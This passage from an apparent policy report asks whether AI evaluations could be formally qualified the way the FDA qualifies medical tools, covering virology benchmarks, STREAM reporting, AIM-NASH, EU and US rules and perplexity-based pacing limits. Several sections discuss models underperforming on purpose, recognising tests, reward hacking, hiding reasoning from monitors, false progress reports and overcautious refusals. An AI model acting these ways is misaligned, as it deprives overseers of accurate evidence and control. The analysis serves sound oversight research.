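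All three developers used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions similar to the hypothetical biology evaluation. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the easier version had not detected.

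Google's report also gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. A regulator with all three reports could not have reliably ranked the models, even though the developers had used nearly the same test.

### What would a public qualification add?

Qualification would settle which version of a test rival developers run, how they run it and which decision the score can support. A small company could then use the test without designing and defending its own, while larger companies would lose some freedom to choose the version that makes their models look safest.

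With formal qualification, regulators would not have to reconsider the test for every model, but the KCCQ precedent suggests that this is true only if the qualification specifies which decision the test can support. If a regulator certified the biology test only as a "measure" of troubleshooting, each reviewer would still have to decide whether a low score justified releasing a model without stronger safeguards.

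Qualification would give outside testers a public procedure for checking developers' results, but a regulator would still have to separately require developers to give them access to models with the safeguards off.

### Could reporting standards and precedents do most of this sooner?

Reed and colleagues took their criteria from STREAM, a reporting standard presented in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers who follow it report, among other things, the exact model tested, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, the uncertainty in the scores and how well humans did. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body instead.

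Following such a standard can take little work, since some of the missing details, such as the number of questions, are already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. STREAM also asks developers to report when they depart from a test's usual method, which would help readers spot a problem like the one with the virology scores. But disclosure alone would not have produced comparable scores, which SecureBio got only by running both models on the harder version.

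McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation, so a developer could meet every criterion with a test that doesn't predict misuse. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, not uplift studies or red-team exercises. It is still unclear whether STREAM has improved reporting, because the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined came out before the standard did. Reed and both coauthors also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that applying it takes some subjective judgment.

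Published precedents could supply some of what a reporting standard lacks. Each time a regulator relied on an evaluation, it could publish which test it accepted, for what decision and why. It could also explain why it rejected a test, so that other developers would not repeat the mistake. Unlike the FDA, a new AI regulator could make publication a condition of review from the start, with exceptions for dangerous details. The first precedent would be available once the regulator made its first decision.

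With case-by-case acceptance, later decisions may copy an early one that rested on thin evidence. The regulator could reduce this risk by stating how confident it was and what would change its mind. Relying on precedent also provides no funding for the laboratory trials needed to validate a test for the whole industry.

A reporting standard and published decisions would probably give rivals and outside testers most of what they need, years before a program like the FDA's could qualify its first test. Qualification would still be worthwhile for a few tests that many developers use for the same serious decision, especially if validation costs more than any one developer would pay. The regulator could wait until it had relied on a test for several models, then pool the results and decide whether to qualify it. It would have to count those earlier decisions as evidence and update its ruling as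 more evidence accumulated to avoid repeating the KCCQ's history.

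## What has the FDA done when the tool or the product is itself AI?

The FDA has had to judge AI both as a measuring tool and as a medical product. In December 2025 it qualified AIM-NASH, PathAI's liver biopsy software. In August 2026 it asked the public how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Its device center also accepts data sets as tools, so a developer could ask it to qualify a test for medical AI.

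### Software that reads liver biopsies

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH) is a severe fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer. In drug trials, pathologists examine a sample of each patient's liver and score it for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), the cell swelling known as ballooning (0 to 2), and scarring (0 to 4). Companies use the scores to choose patients and to judge whether the drug worked. But according to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), pathologists' agreement on inflammation and ballooning is only poor to moderate, and training has not fixed the problem.

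Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) reports that PathAI trained the software on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, covering over 5,000 biopsies from nine trials. One part of the system marks features such as fat and scar tissue in the image. A second part, trained on scores from 10 expert liver pathologists, turns those marks into the four scores. PathAI tested the system on two sets of biopsies held out of training, against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and then froze it for validation.

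In most of the validation studies, the reference answer came from a panel. Two pathologists scored each biopsy, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers then compared how closely AIM-NASH and individual pathologists matched the panel. They used weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. On the scarring scale, an exact match earns 1 point, a miss by one stage 0.75 and a miss by two stages 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software earns 0.90 on average and chance alone would earn 0.60. Its weighted kappa is:

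(0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

If individual pathologists averaged 0.88, theirs would be 0.70. The software counted as "non-inferior" only if the evidence showed it was worse than the pathologists by no more than a preset margin.

The final study tested AIM-NASH as trials would use it. The tool was non-inferior on fat and scarring and superior on inflammation and ballooning, the two features pathologists disagree on most. PathAI also submitted published studies that used the tool to rescore finished trials, and the EMA concluded that rescoring made the trials' results clearer without biasing them. FDA (2025) describes the evidence more modestly, saying that pathologists using AIM-NASH agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

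These comparisons treat the panel as correct and do not test whether the scores predict liver failure. Drug trials already relied on the scoring system, so PathAI only had to show that its software applied it well. No test of dangerous AI capabilities has a scoring system as well established.

The same design would suit an AI judge that grades open-ended answers in an AI evaluation. Specialists could grade a sample of answers as a panel, and evaluators could check whether the judge matched the panel as closely as individual specialists did. A regulator could qualify the judge on that evidence and decide separately whether the evaluation as a whole predicts harm.

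### The pathologist's role and the frozen model

Neither agency lets the software score biopsies alone. Under the European context of use, one pathologist confirms that the sample is usable, looks for anything else of note, and accepts or rejects each of the four scores. The FDA also makes pathologists fully responsible for the final reading. Trials currently use several experts for this work, so the tool could reduce how many people look at each biopsy. The arrangement's safety depends on how carefully the remaining pathologist checks the scores, and a busy one might accept them all. In an AI evaluation with thousands of answers, a specialist could not feasibly review each one, so the evaluation's judge would need stronger evidence or regular spot checks.

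The European opinion covers only the frozen version of AIM-NASH, used with one model of slide scanner. If PathAI makes a major change, such as adding a lot of new training data, it has to produce more validation data and may have to seek qualification again. The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a drug company that uses an updated version must document even minor changes in its own marketing application. Improving the tool therefore brings back some of the case-by-case work that qualification is meant to remove. The FDA's announcement does not mention updates.

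Evaluators could freeze an AI judge just as easily if they kept their own copy of the model, but they could not freeze one they rented from a company that updated or retired it.

The EMA advised PathAI on its plans in 2021, received the submission in June 2023 and adopted its opinion about 20 months later, on February 27, 2025. The FDA announced its qualification on December 8, at the end of the project described earlier, which took more than five years. The EMA's 20 months exclude the time PathAI spent preparing after the 2021 advice, so the gap between the agencies is smaller than these figures suggest. Both processes still took years, even though the tool could be checked against stored biopsies without waiting for patients to get sicker.

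### Test sets as tools

A set of cases with agreed answers could let a regulator check many companies' AI products in the same way. In a 2023 webinar, FDA staff said the device program would welcome data sets for validating devices. The closest example on the FDA's list of qualified device tools is the University of California San Francisco's Lethal Arrhythmia Database, qualified in March 2024 for cardiology and patient monitoring. Manufacturers could presumably run their monitoring software on its recordings to see whether it detects dangerous heart rhythms.

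There is little other precedent. One project aimed to build a collection of slides, labeled by pathologists, for checking medical AI, and to have it qualified as a device tool. No such collection was among the 21 tools on the list in early 2026. The center publishes evidence summaries only for tools it qualifies, so readers can't tell whether the project was refused or is unfinished. In 2022, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health also offered small businesses funding to build software for evaluating AI devices in cancer care, but the list has no tool of that kind either. It does include several simulations, but they test physical devices. One, for example, predicts how much a metal implant in the thigh bone heats up during an MRI scan.

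The device program has one rule that would suit AI evaluations. The program encourages developers to make their tools public but requires them to disclose only high-level information about the tools and their usefulness. Under a similar rule, a regulator could publish an AI test's context of use and the evidence for it while keeping the questions secret. That would be much harder under the drug program, which must publish submissions, including their data.

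### Chatbots as medical devices

The FDA has authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, none of them appears to use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a possible exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product uses a language model to talk with the patient, but a fixed protocol underlies the conversation. The sources may differ only on whether such a product counts as generative AI.

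The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on August 18, 2026, covers less constrained products. A chatbot can receive almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time, so the FDA says that testing every conceivable input "may be unreasonable" (quoted in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). Medical schools cannot test a student on every possible patient either, so the FDA looked to the way doctors qualify, with an exam followed by supervised practice. The paper is not guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

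The testing a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, much as in the FDA's seven-step framework for AI models. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room is high risk, even though the device only provides information.

The exam, which the FDA calls benchmarking, could cover ten elements. Digital Health Insights sorts most of them into five dimensions of competence: clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and generalizability. The paper itself uses four groups:

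| Group | What testers would check |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its intended use under pressure from users, and admits uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, follow-up questions, calculations such as doses, and clear communication |
| Generalizability | Whether performance holds up when testers repeat or reword questions, and across different groups of patients |
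| Agentic conduct | Whether a device that takes actions plans safely, notices faulty tools, and waits for human approval before irreversible steps |

Excessive caution would also count as failure, for example if a device sent every user to the emergency room or refused questions within its intended use. Otherwise, a developer could pass a safety test with a product that hardly answers anything.

According to Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI-enabled medical device oversight* (2026), companies would set the scope of testing, the scoring rubrics, the graders and the acceptance criteria in advance. Innolitics adds that graders should be independent of the device company and the developer of the underlying model, and that the FDA would apply this requirement to an AI judge too. Testers would examine the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not the underlying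 model alone.

For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as the hypothetical biology test, a model that matches the specialists would instead be a cause for concern.

### Why an exam would not be enough

The FDA says benchmarking may not fully establish how a device will perform in real use. It therefore describes five kinds of "clinical confirmation", in rising order of rigor and exposure of patients:

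1. Run the device on records of real patients' questions or data.
2. Run it alongside real care without showing its output to the people providing the care, known as shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial.

Not every device would need the last of these. The FDA also asks how large such studies should be, which is hard to answer when the errors that matter are rare. If a device handled 3,000 conversations in shadow deployment without a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, or about 1,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations.

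The agency is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Companies might repeat the benchmark periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in performance. Innolitics strongly favors this approach and argues that a study before release captures only one version of a product. It sells engineering and regulatory services to companies that make such devices, and those companies would save money under this approach.

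Device companies often build on a model that another company controls and can update. The paper suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the model's training data, its known failures and the developer's plans for announcing updates, and let device companies refer to that file. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to do this.

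### What commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the idea of general "competency" in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on the October 19 deadline. It wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform, with standards that industry and standards bodies help to write. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, which stand to benefit from narrower tests and a say in the standards. But its scientific point is sound, because a doctor who passes an exam has also spent years in supervised training, while a model can pass without any comparable experience. Active Site's novices, for example, gained little in the laboratory from models with expert-level scores.

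*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, since the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Independent grading is compatible with this if developers pay for the tests and remain liable for the product while someone else scores the answers.

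According to Innolitics, the FDA is also considering testing companies' devices on shared benchmarks instead of having each company build its own test set. A shared benchmark would be a natural candidate for the device center's qualification program. Its context of use would specify which further checks a device needed after passing.

An AI regulator could write a similar condition into a qualification. For example, a developer could give a new coding agent copies of real assignments, record its work without using the results, and compare the agent's progress reports with logs of what it did. This would show whether a test for false progress reports predicts the agent's behavior in ordinary use. This kind of shadow deployment would reveal much less about biological misuse, because few users attempt it and those who do may hide their purpose. For that risk, the nearest equivalents are the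 FDA's third and fifth methods: testers who pose as malicious users, and randomized trials of what novices can do with a model's help.

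## Which AI decisions could a qualified evaluation support?

Lawmakers and AI companies have already set rules under which a developer may have to accept extra legal duties, add safeguards or delay a release, depending on what its model can do. Under a proposal from November 2026, the developer might also have to stop training more capable models. A test could inform any of these decisions, but some need much stronger evidence than others.

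### Classifying models under the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include results on benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's size and its number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception, but the Commission decides. Since August 2025, developers of systemic-risk models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026.

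Computing power is easy to count but is becoming a poorer guide to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Some of those models advanced the frontier. They may still be above the EU's compute threshold, but if training methods keep improving, a developer could eventually produce a leading model below it.

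A test for this decision must show whether a model is about as capable as the best ones. The nearest instrument is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. The scores are imprecise. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The standard also keeps rising, and the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

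If the Commission wrongly designates a model, its developer pays for compliance it didn't need. If it fails to designate a leading model, the duties don't apply to that model until someone notices. Both errors are fairly easy to reverse, so an index could support designation once an outside body had checked that the index ranks models consistently.

An index would be weaker support for an exemption. The developer would benefit from a low score and could get one by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. A model that is mediocre at most tasks but excellent at designing viruses could also score low on a general index.

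### Small updates under the EU code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the developer already considers acceptably safe. The developer must look for new ways the risk could arise and other differences that might increase it. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on short, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

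Such a test only has to detect an increase in ability, which is easier than deciding how much ability is dangerous, but it still has to be precise. The hypothetical 150-question biology test would be too short. If both models answered half the questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 11 percentage points, treating the two results as independent. Narrowing it to 3 points would take more than 2,100 questions, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same ones. The questions also have to be hard enough to distinguish strong models, because two models that both score 98 percent could have very different abilities.

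A false alarm means the developer needs an unnecessary outside evaluation, while a miss lets a more dangerous model avoid one. Small increases in danger could also add up if developers compared each version only with the last. A regulator could qualify a test for this purpose fairly soon if it limited the use to minor updates and required comparison with a fully assessed model.

### Approving or blocking a release

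By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

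*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the FRONTIER bill, introduced in July, which would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. The paper notes that many of the federal and state bills in this area acknowledge a lack of standards for assessing AI. It also argues that an assessment should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined, which is close to the FDA's concept of context of use.

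To block a model, the government needs evidence that it is dangerous. A high score on a sound test whose questions have not leaked shows that the model has the ability being tested, and an uplift trial can show whether people benefit from that ability. Approval requires evidence that the model is safe enough, and a low score is harder to interpret because it may reflect poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance.

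Developers already make their own version of the approval argument. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by setting an upper bound on the risk, and warns that they are running out of tests that can do this. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score no longer shows how far its abilities extend.

Wrongly blocking a model costs its developer revenue and deprives users, including people who defend computer networks, of a useful product, but wrongly approving one could contribute to a catastrophe, and published weights can't be recalled. The earlier calculation suggested that evaluators might have to catch 174 dangerous models without a miss before relying on a low score for the worst harms. No current evaluation is close to that record, so none is ready to be the sole ground for approval. A strong result in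 an uplift trial could justify a temporary block much sooner.

### Triggering stronger safeguards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must explain how they assess models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will apply, but they choose their own tests and thresholds. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and many of 2026's Claude models apparently used fewer. Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the figure to 10²⁵.

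Three other states have focused on who does the checking, but their programs don't settle which tests are good enough. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. California's SB 813 lets the state recognize organizations that evaluate AI but does not require developers to hire them, and Connecticut has a pilot program for up to five such organizations.

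Company frameworks connect tests to safeguards more directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, developers specify worrying capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and explain how test results will affect development or release. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons, though it had not shown that the model had done so. The tests were enough to prompt stronger safeguards, although they could not establish how dangerous the model was.

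For cyberattacks, the test can closely resemble the harm. Evaluators can see whether an agent breaks into a practice network, and they can add human defenders and better security to make the exercise more realistic. In biology, answering written questions is much less like the harm, which is a person making a virus. Uplift trials come closer but take far longer.

A false alarm does more harm if a high score leads directly to safeguards than if it leads only to closer testing, because the developer's filters may refuse legitimate biologists and security researchers. In either case, a dangerous model that scores low could be left without safeguards. A regulator could qualify tests now as triggers for closer testing, starting with tests of cyberattack capability, if it also checked a sample of low-scoring models. It would need a better estimate of the false alarm rate before using a score alone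 to require safeguards.

### A limit on the pace of progress

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to slow AI development before it advances beyond people's ability to monitor it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

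OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Transformer reports that the SAFE AI draft would similarly let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislative principles that also include a speed limit, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

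A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure how well it worked, developers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

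Developers also call this figure pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model reads "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.54. The perplexity is about 4.6, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time.

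OpenAI measured how well its models predict a set of its own computer code. GPT-4o had a log-perplexity of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 had 0.732. This means they typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40, 47 and 48 percent. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 percent, but says he doesn't know what they will be. In a post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction. A limit based on prediction might therefore work even for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

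Progress has been fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's figure fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. At the later rate, the figure would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

### Anthropic's figures and objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with his company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The table combines figures that 机器之心 took from the two companies' charts. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

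| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses can be compared only within each company, because the two companies measured them differently. The capability scores also slightly favor Anthropic, which ran its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at their public settings.

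Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards success. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the capability score rose by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

The second is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse to stay within a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss a subtle change to the last stage of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss,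 so a developer loses almost nothing by raising it. By contrast, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower its score on a capability index.

Kaplan also thinks a limit could make models less safe, because developers would train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Faulty rewards at that stage can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. He supports this with automated tests for misaligned behavior in four models that went through later training together. On a scale where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67.

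Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognizing that it was being tested, which might explain its better result. OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, leaving less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Results from four models from one company aren't enough to show which danger is greater.

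### What a qualification package would have to show

A requestor would first need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one splits the text into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.65. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give them the same score.

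The requestor would also need a large and varied collection of text that no developer had trained on. OpenAI's collection is small and comes from its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the recent acceleration is partly an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily build a shared collection, so the collection is probably the easiest part of the package.

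Next, the requestor would have to show that loss predicts the abilities that matter. A straight line fitted to the ten Claude models for which 机器之心 gives both figures has an R² of about 0.95, well above the 0.65 that researchers often require of a medical surrogate, but this is not surprising because both measures improved as Anthropic's methods improved. For the four OpenAI models at the top of the table, the R² is about 0.01, because most of the progress between them came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would push developers toward this kind of progress. The requestor would therefore need models with the same pretraining but different amounts of later training, and models with the same later training but different amounts of pretraining.

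Loss can also be a misleading measure of predictive accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one. For example, in a task with two possible answers, one model might always give the correct answer a probability of 0.51. Its first choice is then always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. Another model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.30 in the tenth. It is right only 90 percent of the time, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.13.

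The hardest part would be justifying a particular limit. Pachocki's figure of 0.70 comes from extending a trend, and he doesn't know which abilities will appear at that level of loss. Since the aim is to keep models within people's ability to monitor them, researchers could train models to hide misbehavior, measure how often monitors miss it, and see whether that rate rises sharply below some level of loss. This would give the limit a defined concept of interest, and the companies already have models at many levels of loss.

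Finally, the requestor would need to consider what happens when developers act on the limit. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance suddenly when someone lifted or broke it. They still favor a limit on loss as one of several measures because it would buy time. But stopping a company unnecessarily would be expensive and would help any rival outside the agreement, while failing to stop one in time could mean losing control of its models.

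Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. An index is harder to game and reflects all of a model's training. But in Epoch's version, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro is about 7 points wide, roughly the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best unreleased model. A fixed limit would often fall within a model's margin of error.

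Both companies worry about AI that builds its successors without human control, and the measures of AI research are closer to that concern. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also considers AI's share of the work and progress in monitoring to be at least as important as model performance.

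But public evidence on these measures is hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An FDA-style program that publishes its data could not easily use such evidence.

Perplexity could be useful much sooner as a trigger for outside testing within one company. If a new model's perplexity were well below that of the last fully assessed model, outside evaluators would test the new model before the company used it widely in its own research. This would not require comparisons between companies or a universal threshold. Because perplexity does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, a large rise in the capability index should trigger the same check.

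### Which uses should come first?

The table ranks the candidate uses by how soon a regulator could reasonably qualify a test for them. The order is a judgment based on how much harm an error would do and how much evidence exists.

| Rank | Use | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closer testing for cyber or biological misuse | How often the test misses dangerous models |
| 2 | Lighter assessment of minor updates in the EU | Enough hard questions to detect small increases |
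| 3 | EU designation of a model below the computing line | Independent checks of a capability index |
| 4 | Closer testing after a large drop in loss | Independent text and a way to detect gaming |
| 5 | Stronger safeguards after a high score | The false alarm rate |
| 6 | Exemption for a model above the EU line | Proof that a low score reflects low ability |
| 7 | A temporary block on release | More uplift trials with current models |
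| 8 | A shared limit on capability growth | A justified threshold and evidence of the limit's effects |
| 9 | Release on the basis of a low score | A very low miss rate, and proof that models did not underperform |

The ranking mostly supports the hypothesis that tests will be good enough to trigger closer scrutiny before they are good enough to justify release. Many false alarms are acceptable when a test only triggers scrutiny, because a better test follows. When a low score permits release, there may be no later check, and the developer has a reason to want a low score.

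The EU rule for minor updates is an exception. It reduces scrutiny but still ranks second, because the new model only has to be compared with one that evaluators have already examined in detail. A limit on the pace of progress is an exception in the other direction. It responds to signs of growing capability, as a trigger does, but it needs much stronger evidence because it stops development instead of starting another test.

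Triggers also stop being informative when every leading model sets them off. OpenAI's o3 already outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions in early 2025, so every leading model would probably pass a threshold near expert level now. A regulator might as well require closer testing for all of them and use the cheaper test to find out which smaller models have reached the threshold.

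## Would a qualified evaluation become obsolete or gamed?

The FDA's ruling on fibrinogen can stay useful for years because COPD and human blood change slowly. A ruling on an AI evaluation could stop being useful within months. Models might improve until nearly all get top scores, or developers might train a model to get the score they want without changing how dangerous it is. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

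### How far models advance during a review

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Most of its tasks involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a slower rate, about 7 months, for 2019 to 2025. The table applies both rates to the FDA's timetable:

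| Period | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, for comparison | 10 times | 3 times |
| 19 months, the FDA's total target for reviews | 39 times | 7 times |
| 32 months, the median time to prepare a biomarker plan | 470 times | 24 times |
| 47 months, the median for a surrogate endpoint | 8,500 times | 105 times |

At the faster rate, the length of tasks that models can manage would double about five times during the FDA's reviews and about nine times during the preparation of a typical plan. A requestor who started work when models could manage one-hour tasks would submit the plan when models could manage 470-hour tasks, equal to about 12 weeks of full-time work.

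Nobody knows whether the faster rate will last that long, but it doesn't seem to result from the way METR times people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for failed human attempts and rough estimates of task length. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be 4 or 23. A regulator could use the trend to plan its reviews but should be wary of setting a threshold in hours.

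Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of length beyond 30 minutes. Leading models' time horizons are well beyond 30 minutes, so this complicates comparisons with early models more than forecasts of the next few doublings.

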